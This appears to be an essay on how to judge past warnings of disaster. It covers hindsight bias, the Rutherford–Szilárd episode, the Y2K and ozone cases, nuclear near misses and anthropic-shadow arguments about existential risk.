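The same warning can look alarmist or prescient depending on what followed. Suppose that informed people at the time should have put the chance of some harm at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and that knowing the outcome doubles the odds an analyst assigns to it. An analyst who knows that the harm occurred will put the earlier chance at about 18 per cent, while one who knows that it didn't will put it at about 5 per cent. If a precaution was worth taking at any risk above 8 per cent, the first analyst will call the people who ignored the warning negligent, and the second will call the people who gave it alarmists.

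Knowing the outcome can also distort judgments of legal negligence. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski about a city that had decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge. Participants had to call the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. Among those who knew only what the city had known, 76 per cent thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Among those who also knew that a flood had occurred, 57 per cent found the city negligent.

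Case studies add to the problem because their writers choose which facts to include. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor whom Fischhoff quotes, observed that it is much easier to separate relevant signals from irrelevant ones after the event. Someone writing about a disaster will naturally describe the memo that predicted it, but will probably leave out the memos from the same month that predicted other disasters. Readers need those other memos to judge whether anyone should have acted.

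The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal lost its flexibility in the cold. Engineers had seen signs of trouble with the seals, but Yudkowsky points out that preventing the accident would have required attention to every warning sign that looked as serious as those did. If forty problems had looked equally serious and each took a week to investigate, preventing the accident would have meant a delay of forty weeks, though a critic who remembers only the seals will think one week would have been enough.

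Readers who know that an alarm was false forget how uncertain the question was at the time. Victorian doctors who feared that railway travel could damage the brain had no record, as modern readers do, of people who had travelled by train all their lives. But the Nixon study found a much weaker bias for events that hadn't happened, so hindsight may make true warnings look obvious more than it makes false ones look silly. False alarms also look silly because the people who collect them pick the silliest ones.

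Hindsight bias won't distort a simple count of how many warnings came true if the claims are precise. The danger is greater when an analyst asks whether a warning was reasonable, or looks for early signs that separate true warnings from false ones, as Mazur did and as Clarke and Eddy did for their "Cassandra coefficient". Someone who knows which warnings came true may easily describe the people who gave them as careful and those who gave false warnings as shrill.

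An analyst who underestimates how surprising past events were will also expect too few surprises in future. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), which looks back on Fischhoff's experiments, warns that people who see no surprises in the past can meet many in the future. This overconfidence is especially dangerous with existential risks, because nobody would get to learn from the surprise.

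### Rutherford and Szilárd

Russell's favourite example of a failed dismissal looks different when considered with the evidence available at the time. On 11 September 1933, Rutherford spoke at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. Newspapers reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in London. By his own account, he thought of a chain reaction while crossing a street.

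Rutherford had good evidence for what he said. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, while a proton carried half a million or less. But nuclei are tiny and repel protons, so even at the higher energies only roughly one proton in 100 million caused a split. On those figures, the experimenters got back about one three-millionth of the energy they put into the beam, and a somewhat better beam would not have closed that gap.

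James Chadwick, also in Rutherford's laboratory, had discovered the neutron in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them, but producing them required the same wasteful bombardment. Szilárd realized that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would supply its own neutrons. One neutron would lead to two, then four, then eight, and after 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

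Szilárd did not know whether any such element existed. He considered beryllium and later indium, but neither worked. By December 1938 he had nearly given up on the idea, and he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent it was keeping secret. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that neutrons split uranium, and within weeks Szilárd had changed his mind.

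In 1933 it was reasonable to think that no known process could produce useful power but that an unknown one might. Rutherford was right about the processes he was describing. If he meant that nobody would ever find a better one, he was overconfident, since physicists had discovered the neutron only the year before. It is unclear from his reported words whether he meant this, but Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, recalled that Rutherford had privately advised him to keep an eye on nuclear research, which suggests that he had not ruled out a better process.

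Szilárd's idea was excellent, but its success doesn't show that he had good grounds for confidence. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on a fact about uranium that nobody knew in 1933. If splitting uranium had released too few neutrons to keep the reaction going, Rutherford's remark would now be forgotten or cited as sound judgement. A physicist who gave the idea a 5 per cent chance of working in 1933 might have been sensible, because things with a 5 per cent chance sometimes happen.

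People retell the story because it has two famous men, a confident dismissal and a reversal within a day, but those qualities also make it misleading. Roese and Vohs report that the better a story explains how one event led to another, the stronger the hindsight bias. They add that a surprising outcome can also strengthen the bias if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. Here the explanation is that eminent scientists are complacent, but this leaves out the arithmetic that made Rutherford's view reasonable.

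Retelling has also made the details more striking. In some versions Rutherford calls the nuclear chain reaction impossible, but nobody had yet proposed one when he spoke. The interval of less than a day between the speech and Szilárd's idea rests on what Szilárd remembered decades later, after the bomb had made the moment historic. His 1934 patent applications are better evidence, but they confirm only that he had the idea within months of the speech.

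### Imagining a different ending

Readers who want to resist the feeling that an outcome was inevitable can imagine how things could have gone differently. A close-call counterfactual is a claim that a small change would have led to a very different result, for example that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly ended in nuclear war. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts often used such claims to defend a failed forecast as almost right, but seldom to concede that a successful one had almost been wrong.

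Experts treat the more distant past in a similar way. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) reports studies of professional observers of world politics. Those who were strongly committed to a general theory and preferred definite explanations were more likely to reject claims that an outcome their theory explained had almost not happened. For instance, someone who believes that nuclear weapons reliably keep rivals from fighting has a reason to doubt that the missile crisis came close to war.

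When a disaster that someone warned about does not happen, the person who gave the warning can say that it was narrowly avoided, and a critic can say that there was never any danger. Either may be right, but each would probably have made the same claim whatever the evidence showed.

Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow also tested whether experts could come to see a known outcome as less inevitable. They asked experts on the missile crisis how likely a peaceful ending and the more violent alternatives had been at successive points. Some experts judged the violent alternatives as a single group. Others first divided them by whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean, whether it killed more than 100 people and whether anyone used nuclear weapons.

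Experts who considered the violent endings in detail gave them a higher probability, but their probabilities for peaceful and violent endings then added up to more than 100 per cent, which is impossible. Tetlock and Lebow warn that the more effort experts put into exploring alternatives, the more they risk assigning too much probability to too many of them.

In a hypothetical example, a historian gives a peaceful ending a 70 per cent chance and all violent endings together 30 per cent. The historian then considers eight kinds of violent ending one at a time and gives each 8 per cent, because each seems possible. The violent endings now add up to 64 per cent, which brings the total to 134 per cent.

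Scaling the figures down to a total of 100 per cent gives the violent endings 48 per cent. But if the historian had considered sixteen kinds of violent ending and given each 5 per cent, the scaled figure would be 53 per cent. The result depends on how finely the historian divides the list, which has nothing to do with how close the world came to war. Imagining alternatives can therefore correct a belief that peace was certain, but it can't show how likely war was, no matter how many ways to disaster someone can describe.

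### What the remedies achieve

Warning people about hindsight bias does very little. Yudkowsky reports that in the drawbridge experiment, 57 per cent of the people who were told of the flood found the city negligent. In a third group, which was also told to avoid hindsight bias, 56 per cent did. Fischhoff's students did only slightly better when he asked them to ignore the outcome. Guilbault and colleagues found that, overall, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not report smaller effects than other studies.

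Giving reasons for each possible outcome seems to work better than simply trying to be fair. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which physicians read a patient's symptoms, considered several possible diagnoses and learned which one was correct. Some of them also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true, which reduced their hindsight bias but did not eliminate it. An analyst could similarly write down why an informed person might have expected the harm in the case of a false alarm, or doubted it in the case of a true warning.

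The list of alternatives should be short. In several experiments, people who had to produce ten explanations of how things could have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias than people who had to produce two. They found it hard to think of ten, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were implausible. Roese and Vohs recommend no more than two or three. A long list can make the alternatives seem far-fetched or, as in the missile crisis study, lead people to assign them too much probability in total.

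Expert knowledge of the subject does not reliably protect against this bias. The 1991 review found less bias among people who knew the subject well, but Guilbault and colleagues found no such relationship in a larger comparison that used a stricter definition of expertise.

Working from dated documents solves one part of the problem, because a written forecast can't drift towards the outcome as a memory can. This is how Fischhoff and Beyth could detect their students' errors. But documents don't remove the sense that the outcome was inevitable or foreseeable. Fischhoff's students all had the same description of the war, and those who knew an ending still read it differently. A historian with a complete archive is in much the same position, and also has to choose which of thousands of documents to quote. A rule such as reading everything an agency received in a given month would limit that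 choice, but how much it would reduce the bias is an open question.

Hiding the outcome from assessors is the strongest remedy, because an outcome they don't know can't influence them. Knowing the outcome shifted estimates in Fischhoff's experiments by an average of about 11 percentage points, and it changed the majority verdict in the drawbridge case. To judge a past warning without this effect, one person could prepare a file that stops on the date of the warning, and others could use it to estimate how likely the harm was. The person preparing the file must either not know the outcome or select documents by a fixed rule, because their choice of documents might otherwise reveal it.

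Famous cases are hard to judge blind because assessors recognise them. Almost every assessor would recognise a file about a safety test at a Soviet nuclear reactor in April 1986, even without the name Chornobyl. Removing the technical details would disguise the case better, but assessors need those details to judge the danger. Even a perfect disguise would fail in the Rutherford case, because every physicist now knows that uranium can sustain a chain reaction. Fischhoff chose events that his students were unlikely to know. Anyone who wants blind judgements of old warnings would do best to choose similarly obscure cases, such as forgotten controversies from a catalogue like Lawless's.

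## When a warning may have prevented the harm

Blind assessors can judge whether a warning was reasonable, but that judgment doesn't establish whether the danger was real. If people acted on the warning and nothing happened, the outcome may not settle the question either, because there may have been no danger or the precautions may have removed it. In *The last word on Y2K*, the economist Brian Arthur (2000) invented a German town that paid rat preventers a great deal of money before the year 1000. No rats appeared when the century turned, and the city fathers felt ashamed of the scare.

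### What a quiet outcome is worth

Suppose a danger has a 50 per cent chance of being real. If it is real, it will certainly strike unless people act, and action averts it 80 per cent of the time. Once people have acted, a quiet outcome has a probability of 80 per cent if the danger was real and 100 per cent if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the danger was real becomes

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

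The quiet outcome therefore lowers the chance only from 50 to 44 per cent, which is about one decibel of evidence. If nobody had acted, the same outcome would have lowered the chance to zero.

| How often action averts a real danger | Chance that the danger was real, after a quiet outcome |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 20% of the time | 17% |
| 50% of the time | 33% |
| 80% of the time | 44% |
| Always | 50% |

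The more effective the precautions, the less we can learn from the absence of harm about whether the danger was real. The absence of harm can also be weak evidence when nobody acted. Suppose a danger has a 50 per cent chance of being real and, if real, a 10 per cent chance of striking in a given decade. Ten years without precautions or harm would lower the chance that it is real to 47 per cent.

Ignoring prevention can badly distort a count of past warnings. Suppose that 50 of 100 warnings concern real dangers, and that people act on all 100 and prevent the harm in 80 per cent of the real cases. Harm then occurs in ten cases. An analyst who counts the other 90 as false alarms will report that 10 per cent of the warnings were right, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

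The analyst corrects the count by taking the share of warnings that came before harm and dividing it by the share of real dangers that precautions fail to stop. Here that is 10 per cent divided by 0.2, or 50 per cent. But the answer depends heavily on how well the precautions worked, which is usually in dispute. The same ten disasters imply that 20 per cent of the warnings were right if precautions averted only half of the real dangers, and that all of them were right if precautions averted nine in ten.

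### The year-2000 bug

Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so software could read 00 as 1900 and go wrong when it compared or subtracted dates. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, calls this a sensible decision in the 1960s, when storage was very expensive. The habit lasted mainly because programmers didn't expect their programs to still be in use in 2000. Thomas led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on the bug, so he is not a neutral source, but nobody disputes this part of his account.

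Most organisations put off repairs until the late 1990s and then spent heavily. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites an estimate of about $100 billion for American government and business. Other estimates ranged from $134 billion to $225 billion. The often repeated worldwide figure of $500 billion came from a Newsweek journalist.

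Hundreds of things went wrong in January 2000, nearly all of them small. The committee's list includes $50 million in Medicare payments that arrived a day late, 800 slot machines that shut down in Delaware, and problems at the ground station of an American intelligence satellite system. *Year 2000 Bug Triggers Few Disruptions* (Los Angeles Times, 2000) reported that a video shop in New York State had charged a customer $91,250 for a film that appeared to be a hundred years overdue. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that program managers from governments and large companies, who met later that month, considered 80 per cent of the failures insignificant, while 16 per cent had briefly interrupted a service and 4 per cent had interrupted one significantly.

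The people who ran the repairs believed they had averted a crisis. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which national coordinators had set up under the United Nations, concluded that without the repairs the bug would have seriously disrupted finance, health care and government services. Those doing the work had also been unsure beforehand that every system would run. When an annoyed listener asked Joe Weiss of the Electric Power Research Institute why he hadn't told people that the power grid would work, Weiss replied that the engineers had been fairly confident but didn't know, because they might have missed something (quoted in Umpleby).

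The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. He thinks most organisations should have waited and fixed whatever broke, because computers make mistakes all the time and organisations are used to correcting them. In his view, only a few systems that had to run without interruption needed more. He had made this argument in print in 1999, so it wasn't a product of hindsight.

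One of Quiggin's arguments used evidence available before 2000. The consultancy Gartner Group had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, as accounting systems began to handle dates in 2000. That implied about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Since no critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, his best estimate for critical failures in 2000 was zero.

But by the rule for surgeons' operations without a death, zero failures is compatible with an expected number of up to three. Doubling that gives about six critical failures in 2000, which is still far from a collapse. A bigger weakness in the argument is that 1999 mostly tested financial software. A Gartner chart in the Senate committee's report shows a separate spike at the turn of the year for embedded systems, the chips that control machines such as lifts and pumps, and the lack of failures in 1999 is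 weak evidence about those.

### Italy and the small firms

Quiggin's strongest evidence comes from places that did little to prepare and had no serious trouble. Italy used computers widely, but its official body for the Y2K bug first met in February 1999. Its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. A British group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries around the new year.

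Italy was a poor comparison group because outsiders had been repairing its systems. When the government's coordinator began calling the main utilities, they told him they had already fixed the problem. According to Umpleby, multinational companies had been working with utilities and important businesses there without telling the government. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a news report from January 2000, says that Motorola had paid for overtime to keep paging and radio networks in Italy running. American and European organisations had also helped engineers in Russia and Ukraine.

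Late starters could also do the work more cheaply. In 1996, repairing business software cost one or two dollars per line of code, but automated tools later cut this to a few cents. The International Y2K Cooperation Center compared spending in 50 countries, adjusted for how many automated systems each had, and its index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. If the price fell from a dollar to three cents a line, late starters could spend about a thirtieth as much for the same work. Even at equal prices, Sweden would then have spent about five times as much as Bulgaria, so the fall in price probably explains much of the gap but not all.

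Quiggin reasonably replies that if Italy could safely copy what others had learned, Australia could have done the same and saved much of the estimated A$12 billion it spent. Some countries probably could have waited, but not all of them, because someone had to write the tools and find out which devices were faulty.

Small firms are a better comparison group in one respect, because many of them did nothing to prepare. Before 1 January 2000, The Christian Science Monitor's *The challenge of Y2K* reported a survey suggesting that up to 1.5 million American employers planned to ignore the threat. Most of them seem to have been fine. A government help centre for small businesses received about 40 calls on 3 January, the first working day of the year, which was about the same number as on the days before (Hoover, 2000, *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble*).

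But these firms faced less risk to begin with. ESJ's *Small Businesses Ignore Y2K at Their Own Peril* (1999) reported that 95 per cent had no critical software more than five years old. Their experience shows that an office with fairly new computers could do without an expensive inspection, but not what would have happened to a bank that still depended on programs from the 1970s.

Many failures also went unreported. According to the Senate committee, 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had described many in those countries. The committee's own list, which it could not verify, includes malfunctions at more than 15 per cent of France's small businesses. If that figure is even roughly right, it supports both sides, because the bug was real and common but French firms dealt with it so easily that hardly anyone noticed.

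The question of whether "Y2K" was a false alarm covers several warnings. The warning that old business software would mishandle dates was true, but the warning that chips would fail everywhere was mostly false. Analysts had forecast a chip failure rate of 2 to 3 per cent, while tests in late 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. Some of the spending that now looks wasted paid for the tests that showed this.

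It is harder to say how much of the spending was unnecessary. On the first working day of 2000, the research firm International Data Corporation estimated that the United States had wasted $31 billion to $41 billion. That is 23 to 31 per cent of the $134 billion the firm thought the country had spent, so even by this critical estimate, most of the spending was justified. Quiggin would put the share wasted much higher. Looking back after 25 years in *Y2K*, he finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that almost nobody ever evaluated the programme seriously.

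### The ozone layer

Researchers have studied what would have happened without action much more thoroughly for the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would release ozone-destroying chlorine high in the atmosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which, with its later amendments, phased out CFCs.

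Paul Newman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, ran a model of the atmosphere in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. By 2065 the simulated world had lost two-thirds of the ozone it had in 1980, and the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, found that without the protocol the Antarctic hole would have been about 40 per cent larger by 2013.

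There are good reasons to trust the models, even though nobody can observe these worlds. Chemists had measured the reactions in laboratories, and aircraft flying into the Antarctic hole in 1987 found that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide, a product of those reactions, was high. The harm had also begun before governments acted, so the models didn't have to predict an effect that nobody had seen. Researchers can check whether a model reproduces observed ozone levels, then rerun it with only the amount of CFCs changed. Nobody had anything comparable for the world's computers in 1999.

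The least certain part of the calculation is how much CFC production would have grown without a treaty. At 3 per cent a year, it grows about tenfold between 1987 and 2065, but at 1 per cent it only doubles. Some governments would probably have restricted CFCs anyway, as the United States had already done for most spray cans in 1978, so the treaty may have prevented less damage than a comparison with unlimited growth suggests. This uncertainty affects how much credit the diplomats deserve, but it doesn't weaken the warning, because the chemistry is the same whoever cut the emissions.

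### Nuclear near misses

A near miss is an episode that could easily have ended in disaster but didn't. In some cases, the precautions seem to have come close to failing. Brenda Mackie observes in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing on emergency warnings, that people often confuse near misses with false alarms.

The best-known catalogue of nuclear near misses is *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), by Patricia Lewis and colleagues for Chatham House, a London think tank. It lists 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which they think nuclear weapons came close to being used. Some were false alarms. In 1979 a training tape made American warning computers display a large Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the report was false. Other cases were whole crises, such as the fighting between India and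 Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. The count depends on which episodes the researchers judged alarming enough to include, so a team with a different threshold would get a different number.

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) uses American military records to examine why such incidents happen. According to one theory, organisations can run dangerous technologies safely if they train people well, learn from mistakes and build in backups. According to a rival theory, serious accidents will eventually happen in systems so complicated that people can't foresee how the parts will affect one another. Sagan expected the first theory to fit nuclear weapons well, but found more support for the second.

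One of his examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

Safeguards can also create new dangers. In 1968 an American bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland. It had been circling a radar station there so that commanders could tell an attack on the station from a broken communications line. Sagan points out that if the bomber had crashed into the station, commanders could have mistaken the crash for an attack.

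In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), Bruno Tertrais reviews several dozen alleged close calls and concludes that the world was never really on the brink. In his view, leaders were cautious and the checks worked as intended. In 1979, for example, officers compared the warning on their display with satellite and radar data, found no missiles and stood down. Lewis and colleagues put more weight on individuals such as Petrov, whose good judgement no procedure could guarantee.

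The two sides mostly agree on the events but disagree about how many checks were left when each one ended. Suppose a false alarm must get past three checks that each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, one alarm in 1,000 leads to war. But if the checks tend to fail together, perhaps because everyone is exhausted and expecting an attack, as many as one in ten could. At that rate, thirteen such alarms would pass without war 25 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if the checks are independent.

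On those figures, the absence of nuclear war favours independent checks by about 4 to 1, or 6 decibels. That is too little to settle the dispute, even before allowing for the fact that a nuclear war might have left nobody to compile the catalogue. The details of each case can be more informative than the count, especially whether the escalation was stopped by something designed into the system. The radar data that stopped it in 1979 were part of the design, which is much more reassuring than relying on an officer to reach the runway in time.

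### Why people read near misses as successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people learn from such episodes. In one experiment, participants judged a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or succeeded only because a serious problem happened to do no damage. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission went smoothly, and much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

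In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a possible dust storm or to stop and wait. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more likely to drive on, even though everyone had the same estimate of the chance that a storm would wreck it. Dillon and Tinsley think the earlier escapes made the stated risk feel smaller.

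Becoming more confident after a series of escapes can be reasonable. If nobody knows how dangerous storms are, each safe passage is some evidence that they are less dangerous than people feared. The error in the experiment was letting luck change the response to a known risk.

The way someone describes a near miss can reverse its effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin asked people about protecting a home from a hurricane. Those who learned only that earlier storms had done no damage were less inclined to protect themselves. The effect disappeared when the description made clear how close the storms had come to causing damage. Two historians can therefore lead readers to opposite conclusions about the same incident if one writes that "the system worked" and the other that "the world was minutes from war."

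### Telling a false alarm from an averted harm

Testing the mechanism is often the most direct way to find out whether precautions prevented the harm. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler shut down an assembly plant and set its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system stopped letting anyone in or out, and the time clocks that recorded working hours failed. Thomas also describes tests at the food company Kraft, which examined 832 industrial controllers. About 10 per cent used dates, and 4 per cent of those, or about three controllers, had a fault. These results leave almost no doubt that the Y2K bug existed. They also suggest that faults in industrial equipment were rare and that some would have caused minor failures, such as a locked gate, rather than a catastrophe. Tests can also count against a warning, as they did for the organisms feared at Asilomar and, less firmly, for the 1976 swine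 flu.

Partial failures show what happens where the precautions missed something. The Northern General Hospital in Sheffield failed to protect its Down's syndrome screening software from the millennium bug. From January to May 2000, the program miscalculated mothers' ages and gave about 150 women wrong results. The Independent reported in *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* that four women whom the hospital had told they were at low risk gave birth to babies with the condition.

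Staff had noticed that the results looked odd, but they put this down to a different mix of patients, and a routine audit found the error only after more than four months. This is a serious problem for Quiggin's policy of fixing things when they fail, which works only if people notice the failure in time. The policy would be useless against a danger whose first failure destroyed everything. But an analyst can't tell from one bad case in Sheffield how common such errors would have been elsewhere without knowing how many other systems went unrepaired.

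An untreated comparison group can show whether the danger was real, if the group was in fact untreated and exposed to the danger. In the calculation at the start, a quiet outcome left a 44 per cent chance that the danger was real. If a similar group had done nothing and also had no trouble, that chance would fall to zero. But suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the group had secret help, as Italy did, or little to fear, as the small firms did. Its lack of trouble then lowers the chance that the danger was real only to 32 per cent.

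Thomas quotes an account of two aluminium plants that allow a much fairer comparison. Both ran the same control software, which could not handle the 366th day of a leap year. On 31 December 1996 it shut down the first plant without warning, damaging equipment and delaying production for a long time. Staff at the sister plant in Tasmania heard the news before their own system reached the fault, switched to manual control and avoided the shutdown. The fault was not the two-digit year, and one pair of plants is a tiny sample, but the main difference between the plants was the warning that the Tasmanian staff received.

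## Catastrophes that would have left no one to record them

Engineers could learn from the first aluminium plant because people were still there to describe what went wrong, whereas an extinction would leave nobody to report that a warning had been right. Every historical record comes from a species that survived, and philosophers and scientists disagree about how much this weakens the reassurance people take from the record.

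Survivorship bias is the error of treating the cases that survived a filter as typical of all cases. The philosopher Teruji Thomas gives an example in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). David looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is little or no evidence that the diet is good for the heart, because he would probably have found ten such people even if it were quite unhealthy. But if he had picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Much of the dispute about extinction is over whether humanity's history resembles the first sample or the second.

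An observation selection effect is a filter on evidence that arises because someone must exist to observe it. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a Cold Button Issues blog post, applies the idea to doomsday predictions. It replies to Ryan Briggs's point that predictions of the end of the world have always failed. The blogger answers that this was guaranteed, since nobody would be around to notice a prediction that came true, so the past failures don't show that doomsday preachers are bad at predicting.

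### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives the academic version of this argument. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that would have left no one to observe them. Scientists estimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars by looking at how often such events have happened. The paper argues that these estimates are systematically too low for any event that could have wiped out the people making them.

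They use a simple model, which also appears in Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*. In some period of the past, a catastrophe had a probability P of occurring, and if it occurred, humanity had a probability Q of surviving it. People can exist today in two ways. Either there was no catastrophe, which has a probability of 1 − P, or there was one and humanity survived, which has a probability of PQ. Among the histories that contain people today, the share with a catastrophe is therefore

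PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This is always less than P unless every catastrophe is survivable. Dividing P by it gives what Ćirković calls the overconfidence parameter:

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

If the chance of a catastrophe (P) is 0.5 and humanity's chance of surviving one (Q) is 0.1, only 1 in 11 of the histories with survivors contains a catastrophe. Survivors who estimated the chance from those histories would underestimate it by a factor of 0.55 / 0.1, or 5.5. The factor would be only 1.06 if Q were 0.9, and 50.5 if Q were 0.01. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković concludes that past experience is useless for estimating the risk of events that nobody could survive.

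The arithmetic is correct, and nobody challenges it. The dispute is about whether people should multiply the frequency they find in the historical record by 5.5.

### Particle colliders

Physicists met a version of this problem before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a lump of hypothetical matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Others feared vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. A report for the laboratory argued that cosmic rays cause equally violent collisions far more often. If such collisions were dangerous, one of these disasters would almost certainly have happened already.

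Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, objected to using the Earth's survival as evidence in arguments like this one. They argued that people would find themselves on a surviving planet even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years. They therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on the Earth's survival. Astronomers can see that the other planets have not collapsed into black holes or strange matter, because collapse would change a planet's appearance even though its gravity would stay the same. They can also see many stars more than 10 billion years old.

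This test cannot detect vacuum decay, because light from a destroyed star would arrive at the same moment as the destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay strikes a region once every τ years on average, the region survives for t years with probability e^(−t/τ). Frequent decay would leave few regions intact for long, so most observers would live on planets that formed early.

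Using estimates of when habitable planets form, they calculated the probability of finding oneself on a planet as young as the Earth. If τ were less than 2.5 billion years, the probability would be below 5 per cent. With a stricter threshold of 0.1 per cent, they could still rule out any τ below 1.1 billion years, which makes the natural risk less than about one in a billion per year. The Brookhaven report suggested that natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders, so they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) per year.

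The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, found an error in the argument as first published. A planet's formation date is informative about the risk of a catastrophe only if that catastrophe could also have prevented the planet from forming. This is plausible for vacuum decay, but an asteroid can't destroy a planet before it forms, and a strangelet created earlier would probably not still be nearby when it did. The extended version of the original paper thanks Kent for spotting loopholes and uses the formation date only for disasters, such as vacuum decay, whose risk can't be constrained by observing other planets and stars.

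Kent also disputed the final figure. On the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report, natural disasters would be only ten times as frequent as those from colliders, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ per year. He thought it highly contentious to call even 10⁻¹² "reassuringly small" when the loss would include all future generations. At 10⁻¹² per year, the expected number of deaths among the 6 billion people then alive would be 0.006 a year, so the disagreement is mainly about how much weight to give people who would never be born.

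### Thomas's reply

Thomas argues that people can use the record as it stands, even for catastrophes that could have killed everyone. In his main example, Supervolcano, each generation has one person. Before each generation, there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, knows Q and wants to estimate P. He can tell from the rocks how often volcanoes have erupted, and since he is alive, none of those eruptions ended life. Thomas thinks Jack should conclude that P is close to the frequency he finds, as if he had flipped a coin many times and counted the heads.

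The shadow is appealing partly because of a different case, which Thomas calls Fishing. Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns little or nothing about whether the pond contains small fish, because her net could not have held them. Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past either, so his evidence may seem equally worthless.

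But suppose Sarah knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The size of the holes is then good evidence that there are no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one. For Jack, the equivalent of the holes is the fact that life has lasted for many generations. That would be very unlikely if fatal eruptions were common, so it is good evidence that they are not.

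Barking Dog shows why the chance of survival drops out of the calculation. Jacob flips a coin to find out how often it lands heads. His dog Gemma has a known chance of barking each time she sees heads, but she stays silent throughout. Once Jacob has counted the heads, her silence gives him no further information about the coin, because the probability of silence depends only on how many heads there were.

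Jack's calculation has the same form. If there were k eruptions in n periods, the probability of that particular history, including survival, is

P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The last term is the same for every value of P, so it cancels when Jack compares two possible values, leaving the formula for a coin.

This is consistent with the factor of 5.5. The following table shows the evidence from survival and the evidence from the record separately, with Q at 0.1 throughout. A ratio below 1 is evidence for the higher rate.

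| Evidence | One quiet period: P = 0.1 against P = 0.5 | One eruption in eleven periods: P = 1/11 against P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived | 1.65 | 281 |
| The record, once survival is taken for granted | 1.09 | 0.26 |
| Both together | 1.8 | 72 |
| The same results from an ordinary coin | 1.8 | 72 |

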